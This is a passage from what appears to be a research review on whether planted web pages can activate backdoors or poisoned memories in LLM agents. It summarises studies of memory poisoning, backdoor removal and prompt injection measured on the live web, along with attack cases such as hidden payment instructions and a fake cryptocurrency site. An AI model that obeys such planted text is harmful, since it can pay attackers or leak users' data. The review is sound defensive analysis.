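Setting the left-hand side to 10.5% gives a *q* of about 0.35%. At that rate, agents would have to read the page about 200 times for an even chance of at least one success. Some prompts are probably much more susceptible than others. If so, the average chance per attempt is higher, though it can't exceed 10.5%. A planted page would therefore be unlikely to activate one chosen agent of this kind, but more likely to activate at least one in a large population.

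The strongest evidence against persistence comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Malice in Agentland*. In the paper, a defender suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will remove the unknown backdoor too.

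In a model with 8 billion parameters, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the 40 cases where the researchers then removed the second backdoor, the original's success rate fell below 5% in 35. Ordinary performance dropped modestly, by about four percentage points in one version of the procedure. The model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger, so the repair had apparently changed how the model responded to the trigger without entirely removing what it had learned about it.

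Huang and colleagues put their triggers in the system prompt or the user's request, so their method still needs testing against triggers in web pages. Their results still weaken the claim that backdoors are permanent. Ordinary clean training barely affects backdoors, but training that targets the link between triggers and actions removes most of them, at least in a small model.

### Rules planted in memory

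A web page can also plant a dormant rule in an agent's memory, without any training. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a report from the security company Forcepoint, describes how this might happen to an office travel assistant. While researching travel disruption, the assistant opens a page that names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and it stores the claim as a fact. When the user asks a month later what to do about a cancelled flight, the assistant recommends the fake company.

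Faizan's report includes a short program that simulates this scenario, but the program contains no language model. It searches a page for set phrases, saves what it finds and repeats it later, so the attack was bound to work. The program makes the mechanism easy to follow, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work on a real assistant.

*Hidden in Memory*, the study of false memories described earlier, provides the missing measurements. It divides an attack into three stages. The assistant must save the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and then act on it. The overall chance of success is

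$$
P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).
$$

The table gives the study's results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions. In these tests, a separate program managed the agent's memory, and the later task was related to the false memory. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on | All three stages |
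|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

These products agree well with the combined rates of 3% to 66% that *Hidden in Memory* reports. The models differed most at the first stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved the false memory, but it acted on the memory more than half the time once it was stored. A model's resistance to saving false memories therefore offers little protection if the memory store is already contaminated.

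The false memories also rarely affected unrelated tasks. When a later task was unrelated, the memory program retrieved only 13% to 18% of the false memories, and the agents acted on at most 17% of those retrieved. A false memory about where to upload files, for example, might have no effect until someone asked the agent to export a file.

The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22. The team had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these figures aren't directly comparable to the 5.5% in the table. They confirm that such attacks can work on real products, but don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

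In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) extended the work to longer periods and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They built 155 sequences of tasks in which a single tool result contained an attacker's text, then let the agent continue its ordinary work. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Some kept the original entry for a long time. In others, the agent could retrieve the false memory, act on it and save a record of having done so. That record also contained the attacker's idea, and would remain if the original entry were deleted.

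In most of this research, an ordinary request from the user activates the stored rule. For example, *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that is planted by a single untrusted tool result and stays dormant until the user brings up a sensitive topic. The outside content causes the compromise, and the attacker doesn't need a second page to activate it. *MemVenom* (2026) comes closer to testing activation by content. It studies web agents whose poisoned memories have no effect until the agent observes something containing the trigger. The trigger then causes the agent to recall those memories and biases its next action. This works like the backdoors in *BadAgent* and *Malice in Agentland*, but with a dormant rule stored in memory.

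### How much applies to the strongest agents

The memory results apply most directly to deployed agents, because researchers obtained them on leading commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since *Hidden in Memory* appeared in May 2026, but the vulnerability comes partly from how assistants are designed to save what they read. *MemoryDojo* found it again in November.

The results on backdoored weights require more extrapolation. The web tests in *BadAgent* and *Malice in Agentland* used models with at most 13 billion parameters and little or none of the training in extended reasoning that leading agents now receive. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in reasoning-trained coding agents, makes a similar point about an earlier study of agent backdoors and adds that newer models undergo far more post-training.

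Some evidence suggests that reasoning ability alone does not prevent a backdoor from working. Matsuoka describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which researchers fine-tuned three open models, including OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, to send out a user's stored data when certain subjects came up. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and those that combined two or three words fired by accident in fewer than 0.3% of cases. The attackers' server then returned relevant-looking material that prompted the agent to gather more information, so outside content helped continue an attack that the backdoor had started. However, the models learned the backdoor last, so the experiment does not show whether one planted earlier would survive a leading model's full training.

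Attack success rose with each increase in model size that Hu and colleagues tested. When the trigger was planted in outside text, the success rate rose from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and a trend across three small models is weak evidence about models many times larger.

An attacker's access matters at least as much as a model's size. A company that downloads an altered copy of an open model and adapts it with clean data is in nearly the same position as the developer in the *Malice in Agentland* persistence test. An outsider can't give a poisoned model to the developer of a proprietary one, but could try to contaminate the public text the proprietary model learns from. The trigger planted this way performed poorly in experiments by Hu and colleagues. The outsider could also try to contaminate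 websites where the developer records its agents, but the published result for that method concerns obedience to an injected instruction. An insider or a compromised supplier could have the same access as the researchers. It is therefore plausible that a harmless-looking page could activate a backdoor in a proprietary frontier model, but these experiments do not demonstrate this.

The software around a model also affects its behaviour, which makes it hard to predict how one product will behave from tests on another. *Hidden in Memory* tested GPT-5.5 in setups modelled on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, and it saved fewer false memories in the Anthropic and Google setups than in the OpenAI one. The setups differed in how they presented documents, how the memory tool worked and which text they treated as trusted.

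## Which agents would encounter a planted page?

A backdoor may stay inert indefinitely if no trigger arrives, as Matsuoka notes. Whether one arrives depends on the agent's exposure, which is how often it receives text that an outsider could have written or altered. An organisation can log what its agents read, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

### The task and the search tool

There is little public evidence about what AI agents read. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers publish for agents, found little information about which environments agents reach. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) says that researchers usually judge browsing agents on whether they finish a task, not on what they encounter while doing it.

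The best data come from chatbots that search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Standing instructions explain some of the variation between models. When OpenAI's o4-mini was given the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched the web on 478 of the prompts instead of 634. It still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

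The search tool then determines which pages the model can choose from. In the donated conversations, searches returned an average of 43 web addresses per prompt in ChatGPT, 41 in Grok, 17 in Claude and 14 in DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Two offices whose staff ask the same questions could therefore have very different exposure to planted pages if they use different assistants.

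The links under an answer are a poor record of what the agent read. Grok cited only 1.8% of the addresses its searches returned, and the highest share was DeepSeek's, at 34.1%. A trigger has to enter the agent's context to work, but the agent doesn't have to cite the page it came from. Counting every returned address can overstate exposure, because a search result may contain only a short extract, and a trigger elsewhere on the page would never reach the agent.

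The difference between citing and retrieving may also explain why two studies seem to conflict. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that OpenAI's search system favoured edited sources such as Wikipedia, Britannica and news agencies, whereas Amani and colleagues found Reddit near the top of ChatGPT's results. *Answer Bubbles* counted citations, while Amani's team counted everything the search returned. The studies also covered different questions, which could also contribute to the difference.

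### Pages that strangers can edit

An outsider can post on some of these pages with an ordinary account but would have to break into others. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "content-injection barrier" for how hard it is to publish something with a given publisher's authority. A newspaper with editors has a higher barrier than an open forum. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) grades each cited page using its address and its domain's registration record. An operator could use the same method to grade the pages its agents read.

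Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how much user-generated content research agents retrieve. These agents run many searches and write a report from the results. The researchers gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Eight platforms for such content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, accounted for 16.7% to 23.4% of the pages retrieved. More than half of those pages were on Reddit.

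The share in a typical office could well be lower, because Zhang and colleagues chose subjects on which people seek advice from other users and manipulation would be profitable. Even among these subjects, questions about cancelling a service kept bringing back the same user-written pages, while questions about weight-loss supplements brought back almost no such page more than once. Repetition makes it easier for an outsider to predict what an agent will read, but it also gives the operator a manageable list of pages to check.

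Commercial research agents show only the pages they cite, and they may read others. On the same questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers have already flooded a Reddit forum with posts to influence AI answers.

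### Familiar platforms and convincing pages

Agents also choose which results to open and which links to follow. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues report that an early version of Anthropic's Computer Use agent followed a Reddit post to a fraudulent shop and gave away its user's card details in all 10 trials. When the researchers gave the agent the shop's address directly, the attack failed all 10 times. They concluded that the agent trusted well-known platforms.

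The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the Reddit post contained an instruction as well as a link, and the wording may have persuaded the agent as much as the platform did. Later work separates the two effects more clearly. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 agent models on choices such as which product to buy or which hotel to book. The models chose an item more often when it was relabelled as coming from a favoured source. They still chose the favoured source's item about two-thirds of the time when it met one requirement fewer than a disfavoured source's item. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that such preferences are strongly correlated across models, so changing models may not remove them.

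A convincing page can also make an agent stop searching sooner. In Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, researchers gave two open models hard research questions and added a false but authoritative-looking document to the search results. The models searched less, grew more confident and gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. When the researchers instead placed one such document per question among more than 100,000 clean ones and let the larger model search for itself, it gave the planted answer to 22.9% of questions.

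The gap between those two figures is mostly due to how often the model found the planted document. If the documents were equally persuasive in both tests, it found the planted one for a little under 30% of questions. The rate would probably be lower on the open web, because Salesforce wrote each document to fit a question it already knew.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) found a similar weakness using an invented set of websites. One false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. GPT-5 made barely more tool calls, 6.61 per question instead of 6.45. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 93% with the false article present, so the questions were answerable. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may check their sources better.

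These results apply only partly to activation content. A false answer does harm if the agent believes it, and reading other sources can correct it. But a trigger takes effect when the agent reads it, whether or not the agent believes the page. Each extra page the agent checks is another chance to encounter a trigger, so an agent that stops early is less exposed. An agent's preference for familiar platforms matters for activation because it affects which pages the agent opens.

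### Sources an agent is told to consult

Some agents read particular pages because they are instructed to. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, which accompanied a conference talk in August 2025, uses the term "watering hole" for attacks on software developers through code repositories. Cursor, a coding agent, had standing instructions to consult a repository's issues (reports of problems) and pull requests (proposed changes), which anyone can write on many public repositories.

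NVIDIA's researchers tested this with a repository they had made up. Cursor recognised one malicious issue and refused to act on it, but a malicious pull request gave them control of the developer's computer. Their attack was a prompt injection against an agent with no hidden rule, but activation content could reach a compromised agent by the same route, because either agent would read the issue or pull request.

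The watering-hole comparison fits software repositories unusually well because maintainers and their agents return to the same repository for years. This gives an outsider who plants content there a known audience, which an open web search does not. The operator can limit this exposure, for example by letting agents read only what approved contributors have written.

### Broad and narrow exposure

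Multiplying the share of visiting agents that a page affects, as worked out earlier, by the number of agents that read it gives *A*, the expected number of activations:

$$
A = R \times c \times s,
$$

Here *R* is the number of readers, *c* is the share of them that carry the matching rule, and *s* is the probability that the rule works. Very different values of *R*, *c* and *s* can give the same *A*.

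Suppose 200,000 agents read a popular page in a month and one in 50,000 of them carries the matching rule. Then four compromised agents have read the page, and if *s* is 80%, the expected number of activations is 3.2. Now suppose a company runs 50 agents, all built from the same altered model, and four of them read an obscure page about the company's software. *R* is only 4, but *c* is 100%, so with the same *s* the expected number is again 3.2.

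The adversary has little control over whose agents respond to the popular page, and the four owners probably have no connection to one another. Security companies and search engines are also likely to fetch it. With the obscure page, all four agents work for the same company and may share passwords, files and backups. Matsuoka warns that such correlated failures can defeat safeguards designed for one faulty agent at a time. Few outsiders would read the obscure page, so the pattern may be visible only in the company's own logs.

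Narrow exposure therefore deserves more of an operator's attention than the small number of readers suggests. A count of visitors to a page is nearly useless without a rough estimate of *c*. Operators can rarely measure *c*, but they can track what their agents read and lower *c* across the group by not building every agent from the same downloaded model.

### Counting exposure in one organisation

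*A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a website can show an agent a different page from the one a person sees. An employee who opens the addresses in a log may therefore check the wrong text, and an outside estimate made with an ordinary crawler may also rely on the wrong text. A useful log keeps a copy of what the agent received, along with the address, the time and the agent's identity.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an organisation's agents read 2,000 pages a day. The organisation has a list of approved sites but does not yet enforce it, and 85% of the pages read are on those sites. Strangers can edit 5% of the pages read on approved sites, mostly through comments and forum posts, and 30% of those read elsewhere.

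| Pages read per day | Before enforcing the list | After enforcing the list |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sites, strangers can edit | 85 | 85 |
| Approved sites, strangers cannot edit | 1,615 | 1,615 |
| Other sites, strangers can edit | 90 | 0 |
| Other sites, strangers cannot edit | 210 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,700 |

Enforcing the allowlist cuts the total number of pages read by 15%. The number of pages read that strangers can edit falls by 51%, from 175 a day to 85. The remaining 85 are on sites the organisation has chosen to trust. If a single discussion platform supplied 60 of them, removing it from the list would leave 25. Whether the listed sites let the public write on them matters more than how many sites are listed.

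The operator can also estimate the chance of meeting at least one planted page in a year. Let *n* be the number of editable pages read in that time and *p* the chance that any one of them contains a trigger matching the agents' hidden rule. If the pages are independent of one another, then

$$
P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n.
$$

Suppose *p* is one in 100,000, another invented figure, not an estimate of how common planted content is. The chance is then 47% without the list, 27% with it and 9% if the organisation also drops the discussion platform.

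In practice, agents return to the same pages, as they did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so 85 readings a day may involve far fewer than 85 different pages. This makes the agents less likely to encounter any planted page, but if a page they read regularly contains a trigger, they will encounter it repeatedly. An operator should therefore count distinct pages as well as total readings.

The calculation also counts the 1,615 other pages on approved sites as safe, but that holds only until someone breaks into one of the sites. VOHO's operators altered the websites of a bank and a county government, which are the kind of sites a careful office would approve. An approved list does not protect against such a break-in, or against a compromised supplier whose content appears on an approved page.

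The list can also keep out useful pages. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight user-written platforms for one research agent, the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and it ran no extra searches to make up the difference. The automatic quality score for its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers caution that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes up its material, so it may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience that people share on forums. That loss would probably matter more to an organisation that asks its agents how to fix obscure software faults than to one that asks about tax law.

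## What has been found on the live web?

The worked example of an office whose agents read 2,000 pages a day used an invented figure for how common planted content is. The rate of indirect prompt injections has now been measured, and at least eight in every million pages on the public web contain one. Nobody has a comparable figure for activation content. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant rule or backdoor was activated and then caused damage across many systems.

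The first finding does not imply anything about the second, because an instruction on a page is not evidence that the agents reading it are compromised.

### Two scans of the same archive

Both large studies of prompt injection on the web searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. The archive includes blogs, forums and comment sections, but it leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or block crawlers.

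Google published its scan in April 2026. A simple search for typical injection phrases had returned mostly harmless pages, such as research papers and security blogs about prompt injection, so the researchers filtered pages in three stages. They first searched for well-known phrases to find candidate pages. Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

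Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others wanted AI to add context to summaries of their pages, recommend their business over its rivals, or stay away altogether. Google labelled two further categories malicious: attempts to steal data and to destroy files. The attempts at theft were few and crude, and the one Google presented was a site author's experiment. Google thought the destructive commands it showed were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

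The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the number could have risen from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. If the base was small, a few sites could account for the rise.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites, and the search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers grouped the matches, discarded the tutorials, code samples and news articles, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. The team found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

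Only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team queried the other two sources specifically for injections. Even these figures are minimums, because the phrase list misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages and anything inside an image.

The number of pages also makes the practice look more widespread than it is. The 9,676 pages belonged to 285 sites, an average of 34 pages each. In the full collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and five of the ten most common templates appeared on one or two sites. Site operators had added most of the injections themselves, and one change to a site's standard page layout can add hundreds at once.

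About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The page's design hid others, bringing the total invisible to an ordinary visitor to 87%.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked for older copies of the affected pages. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, so many injections stay online for a year or more. This figure can't show what share of injections last that long, because the sample excluded pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025. Another check gives better evidence of how long injections last. Of 4,608 injections in the ordinary elements of a page, 34% disappeared within months, by January 2026, for example because a job listing had closed.

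### What the injections ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
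| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Almost all the injections in the largest group were only instructions to produce useless output, such as strings of random numbers. Just 157 contained commands that could delete files or databases.

A page's author may also intend a disruptive instruction as protection. In *consent llm scrapers and poisoning the well*, Bailey explains why a writer might add a hidden instruction to every blog post. Bailey wanted to protect the posts from companies that collect text for language models, and hoped that requesting a very long, pointless answer would cost those companies money or even crash the model. Someone who read only the instruction could not tell that it was meant as protection.

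### How often models obey

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different ones, each with a page where it had appeared. They gave each page to 13 models in four forms and asked for a summary, which made 5,200 runs. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
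| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models obeyed 8% of the time when they read plain text, the highest rate in the study. Larger models obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time on plain text. Two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, together obeyed in five of their 800 runs across all four forms.

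Khodayari and colleagues think giving a model plain text is riskier than giving it the page's code, because converting the page to text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. The instruction then looks like part of the article.

The obedience rates for the two longest forms of the page are low partly because these pages often exceeded the model's input limit, which made the run fail. Excluding failed runs raises obedience to about 1.4% for the full code and 0.3% for the complete server response, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The real gap may be somewhat narrower, because the small models, which obeyed most often, also failed most often.

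The proprietary models flagged the injection in 25% of their runs, and the smallest models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model flagged the injected instruction but still followed it.

These results allow a rough estimate for the office in the earlier example, whose agents read 730,000 pages a year. At the archive's rate, about six of those pages would contain an injection. If the agents obeyed 3.9% of the time, they would follow one roughly every four years. The most likely result would be a nonsensical summary.

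That estimate assumes that agents read the web at random, which they don't. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones. Job listings and shopping were among the worst-affected subjects. An agent that screens job applicants could meet injections much more often than one that looks up tax law. The estimate also relies on a test in which models only wrote summaries. An agent with a payment tool and a task to finish may respond differently, as tests on two fraudulent campaigns showed.

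### Cases from security companies

Three security companies published individual cases in 2026. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described 13 cases in March. The clearest evidence of criminal intent came from a page that sold "military" glasses with an invented discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that screens advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an advertisement checker in actual use.

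Unit 42 graded its cases by the harm they would do if they succeeded. A one-line request to delete a database therefore counts as "critical", even if no agent with access to a database ever read it. The grades help defenders decide which actions an agent should never take on instructions from a web page, but they do not measure how dangerous a given page has been.

Unit 42's statistics also differ sharply from those of Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 put the share of injections aimed at destroying data at 14.2%, whereas destructive commands made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' larger collection. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of injections were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible ones, less than 2% of their total. The two teams used different categories, and Unit 42 did not publish how many pages its own monitoring data covered. The archive used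 by Khodayari and colleagues is the better guide to how common each kind of injection is, because its pages were not selected for looking suspicious.

In April, Sewani described ten cases for Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They included requests for a secret key, a $5,000 payment, a donation and a visit to a website's administration page. Sewani provided no evidence that any agent had complied.

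Some of Sewani's conclusions about intent go beyond the evidence. One page asked AI assistants for a secret key, which Sewani classified as attempted theft. The page also told them not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so its author may have been trying to stop contestants from cheating. Sewani considered the request for $5,000 ready for immediate use because it gave an exact amount and exact steps, but a prankster could be just as precise.

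Sewani also took the reuse of one template across several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse and concluded that it did not show coordination. People copy popular injections, which circulate as jokes and as advice to site owners.

The strongest evidence of a campaign comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July. Its researchers found a site disguised as software documentation that contained instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. They traced it to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub that had ten projects linked to similar websites. The person behind it had made the site easy to find through search engines and had set it up to take money from human developers too. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the small sums might be deliberate, since they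 would stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 models in a sealed environment. The agent made the payment when running on four of them (15%), including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. That rate is well above any in the summarising tests. One likely reason is that the injection presented the payment as a normal step in the task, whereas most injections in the archive asked for something unrelated. Zscaler also set no spending limit, so the result shows what an agent might do without that safeguard.

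The second campaign used a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. The site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one. When Zscaler included the real site among the pages for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

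Zscaler described its results as "measurable real-world impact", but the payments happened only in its own tests. The cryptocurrency account on the first site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments probably came from something else. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental database of AI incidents, lists financial losses among the results of the campaigns, although Zscaler documented none.

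The companies' cases also overlap, so adding up the reports would count some sites twice. The page that asked for $5,000 is in both Unit 42's and Sewani's lists, and a shop for running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Reading the reports together is more useful, because Unit 42 had presented the shoe shop as a single case and Zscaler later connected it to the same GitHub account as the fake software documentation.

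Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a news report on the Google and Forcepoint findings, described the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. Such pages may be becoming more common, given the increase Google measured, but they remain very rare, which makes them hard to find automatically.

### Eight pages in a million

The rate of 9,676 pages in 1.2 billion is about 8 per million, or one in 124,000. When a scanner's target is this rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than discoveries.

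Let *π* be the share of pages that contain an injection, *d* the share of those pages that the scanner detects, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that it flags. The probability that a flagged page really contains an injection is

$$
P(\text{injection} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.
$$

Suppose a scanner detects every injection and wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand. Across 1.2 billion pages, it would correctly flag 9,676 and wrongly flag about 1.2 million, so only one alarm in 125 would be real. At one minute per alarm, a person working full time would need about ten years to check them all.

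The archive probably contains more injections than the phrase search found, but even if there were ten times as many, 12 of every 13 alarms from the scanner would still be false. For half the alarms to be real at the measured rate of injections, the scanner could wrongly flag only about eight harmless pages in a million.

The phrase search used by Khodayari and colleagues came close to that standard, with a false-positive rate of about nine in a million. Even so, more than half of the pages it flagged (10,674 of 20,350) contained no injection. Many harmless matches come from people writing about injections. For example, Unit 42 reproduces several in its report and asks AI agents in an opening note not to follow them, so a phrase search would probably flag the report.

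False alarms are easier to manage for an organisation that scans only what its own agents read. At 2,000 pages a day, a scanner with an error rate of one in a thousand would raise two false alarms daily, which one person could check quickly. Over a year, there would be about 730 false alarms and six real injections. Most of those six would be pranks or protests, so the organisation would still have to decide which ones mattered.

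### Why these scans would miss a trigger

All of the searches described here looked for instructions, but a trigger does not have to be an instruction. For example, the restaurant menu that activated the lunch-ordering agent contained no instructions.

Every stage of Google's process would miss such a menu. The first search would pass over it because it contains no phrase typical of an injection. Gemini would check for text that seems out of place, but an ordinary feature of a menu would not stand out. The human reviewers would see dishes and prices and have no reason to flag the page.

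The study by Khodayari and colleagues excludes triggers by definition, because its reviewers accepted a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated system. If a phrase in the menu had matched their list by chance, they would have been right to discard it, since the page contains no instruction. A longer list would not help find triggers, because all the phrases on it are ways of giving orders to a machine.

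In the formula, *d* is close to zero for a trigger of this kind, so the number of alarms can't be used to estimate how many such pages exist. Neither study is therefore evidence that activation content is present on the web or absent from it. The rate of eight per million applies to instructions and would be the wrong value for *p*, the chance that a page contains a trigger matching an agent's hidden rule.

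A text search could become useful if investigators recovered a trigger from a compromised agent. Khodayari and colleagues used a method that searches each page for thousands of phrases in one pass, so adding another would take little extra computation. Older copies in the archive might also show when the phrase first appeared on a page. The search would work best for an unusual phrase. If the trigger combined two or three ordinary words, as in the Back-Reveal experiment, the search would return many innocent pages with nothing to distinguish them from a planted one.

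Even a search for a known trigger would cover only what the archive had saved, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that the archive would not include content that a site shows only to AI agents. An organisation's own copies of what its agents received would be a smaller but more relevant archive.

### No documented full case

Matsuoka reviewed published research and incident reports, rather than scanning the web, and found no incident that included every step of a full case. Those steps are that a dormant rule or backdoor survives until something activates it, the agent has enough access to do serious damage, the damage reaches many systems, and recovery fails to contain it. Matsuoka did find public evidence for many of these steps separately.

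The nearest incidents each lacked something essential.

| Incident | What it had in common with a full case | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding assistant, July 2025 | An official update distributed an instruction to destroy files and cloud resources | The malicious code contained an error and never ran |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Malware spread through 796 software packages and could erase a user's files under certain conditions | It was ordinary malware, with no AI model involved in spreading or activating it |
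| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Malware planted lasting entries in the configuration of coding agents | The entries ran whenever a session started, without waiting for outside content |
| Malicious skills, 2026 | Researchers confirmed 157 hostile add-ons among 98,380 in public registries | There was no sign of an outbreak spreading between agents |

Mini Shai-Hulud and the malicious skills matter most for activation content because they show that attackers already compromise agents outside the laboratory. The attackers put hostile material into configuration and add-ons, two of the places where a dormant rule can be stored. There is no public record of an attacker storing a rule this way and then activating it through a web page.

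The evidence for backdoors in model weights is weaker. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of one in any released model. The security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, but the danger it documented was ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, not a hidden rule trained into the model. Deleting the file and cleaning the computer would remove that code.

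Matsuoka warns against adding up partial cases. Showing that every step is possible makes the whole sequence credible, but doesn't show that it has happened or how likely it is. The steps may also interfere with one another. For example, an attacker might plant a rule in thousands of agents, but few of them might ever open the page or have permission to delete anything.

The absence of a full case is good evidence that no such disaster had occurred by August 2026, because victims would have noticed their missing files and many would have looked for a common cause. It is much weaker evidence against smaller incidents. If a page caused one compromised agent to leak one document, the owner might never notice, or might blame an ordinary prompt injection, since the two can leave the same log.

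Matsuoka's review also contains only experiments for these smaller cases. The strongest evidence it lists for delayed activation of a poisoned memory comes from researchers who planted the memories themselves. Attackers may have had little need for such an elaborate method. A prompt injection needs no earlier compromise, and an attacker can put one online in minutes and see whether any agent follows it. Planting a rule first makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants agents to do something they would normally refuse, or who needs the page to look innocent when someone inspects it.

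## Can a compromised agent be recognised?

Existing detectors can recognise some compromised agents, but no published method can show that an agent is clean. Successful detection depends largely on when the defender checks. A developer can screen training data before a model learns from it, anyone with the model's files can examine the finished model, and the agent's owner can check each action as the agent attempts it. Checking actions covers the most kinds of compromise, because it applies to dormant rules in memory or configuration as well as to backdoors in the weights.

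The share of attacks a detector catches means little without its false-positive rate, since a program that flagged everything would catch every attack.

### Screening the training data

Boisvert and colleagues tried to detect their own backdoors before training, using four guardrail models (separate models that screen text or actions for harm). The table shows the results for WebArena recordings, some poisoned directly by the attacker and others through an instruction on a page (environment poisoning).

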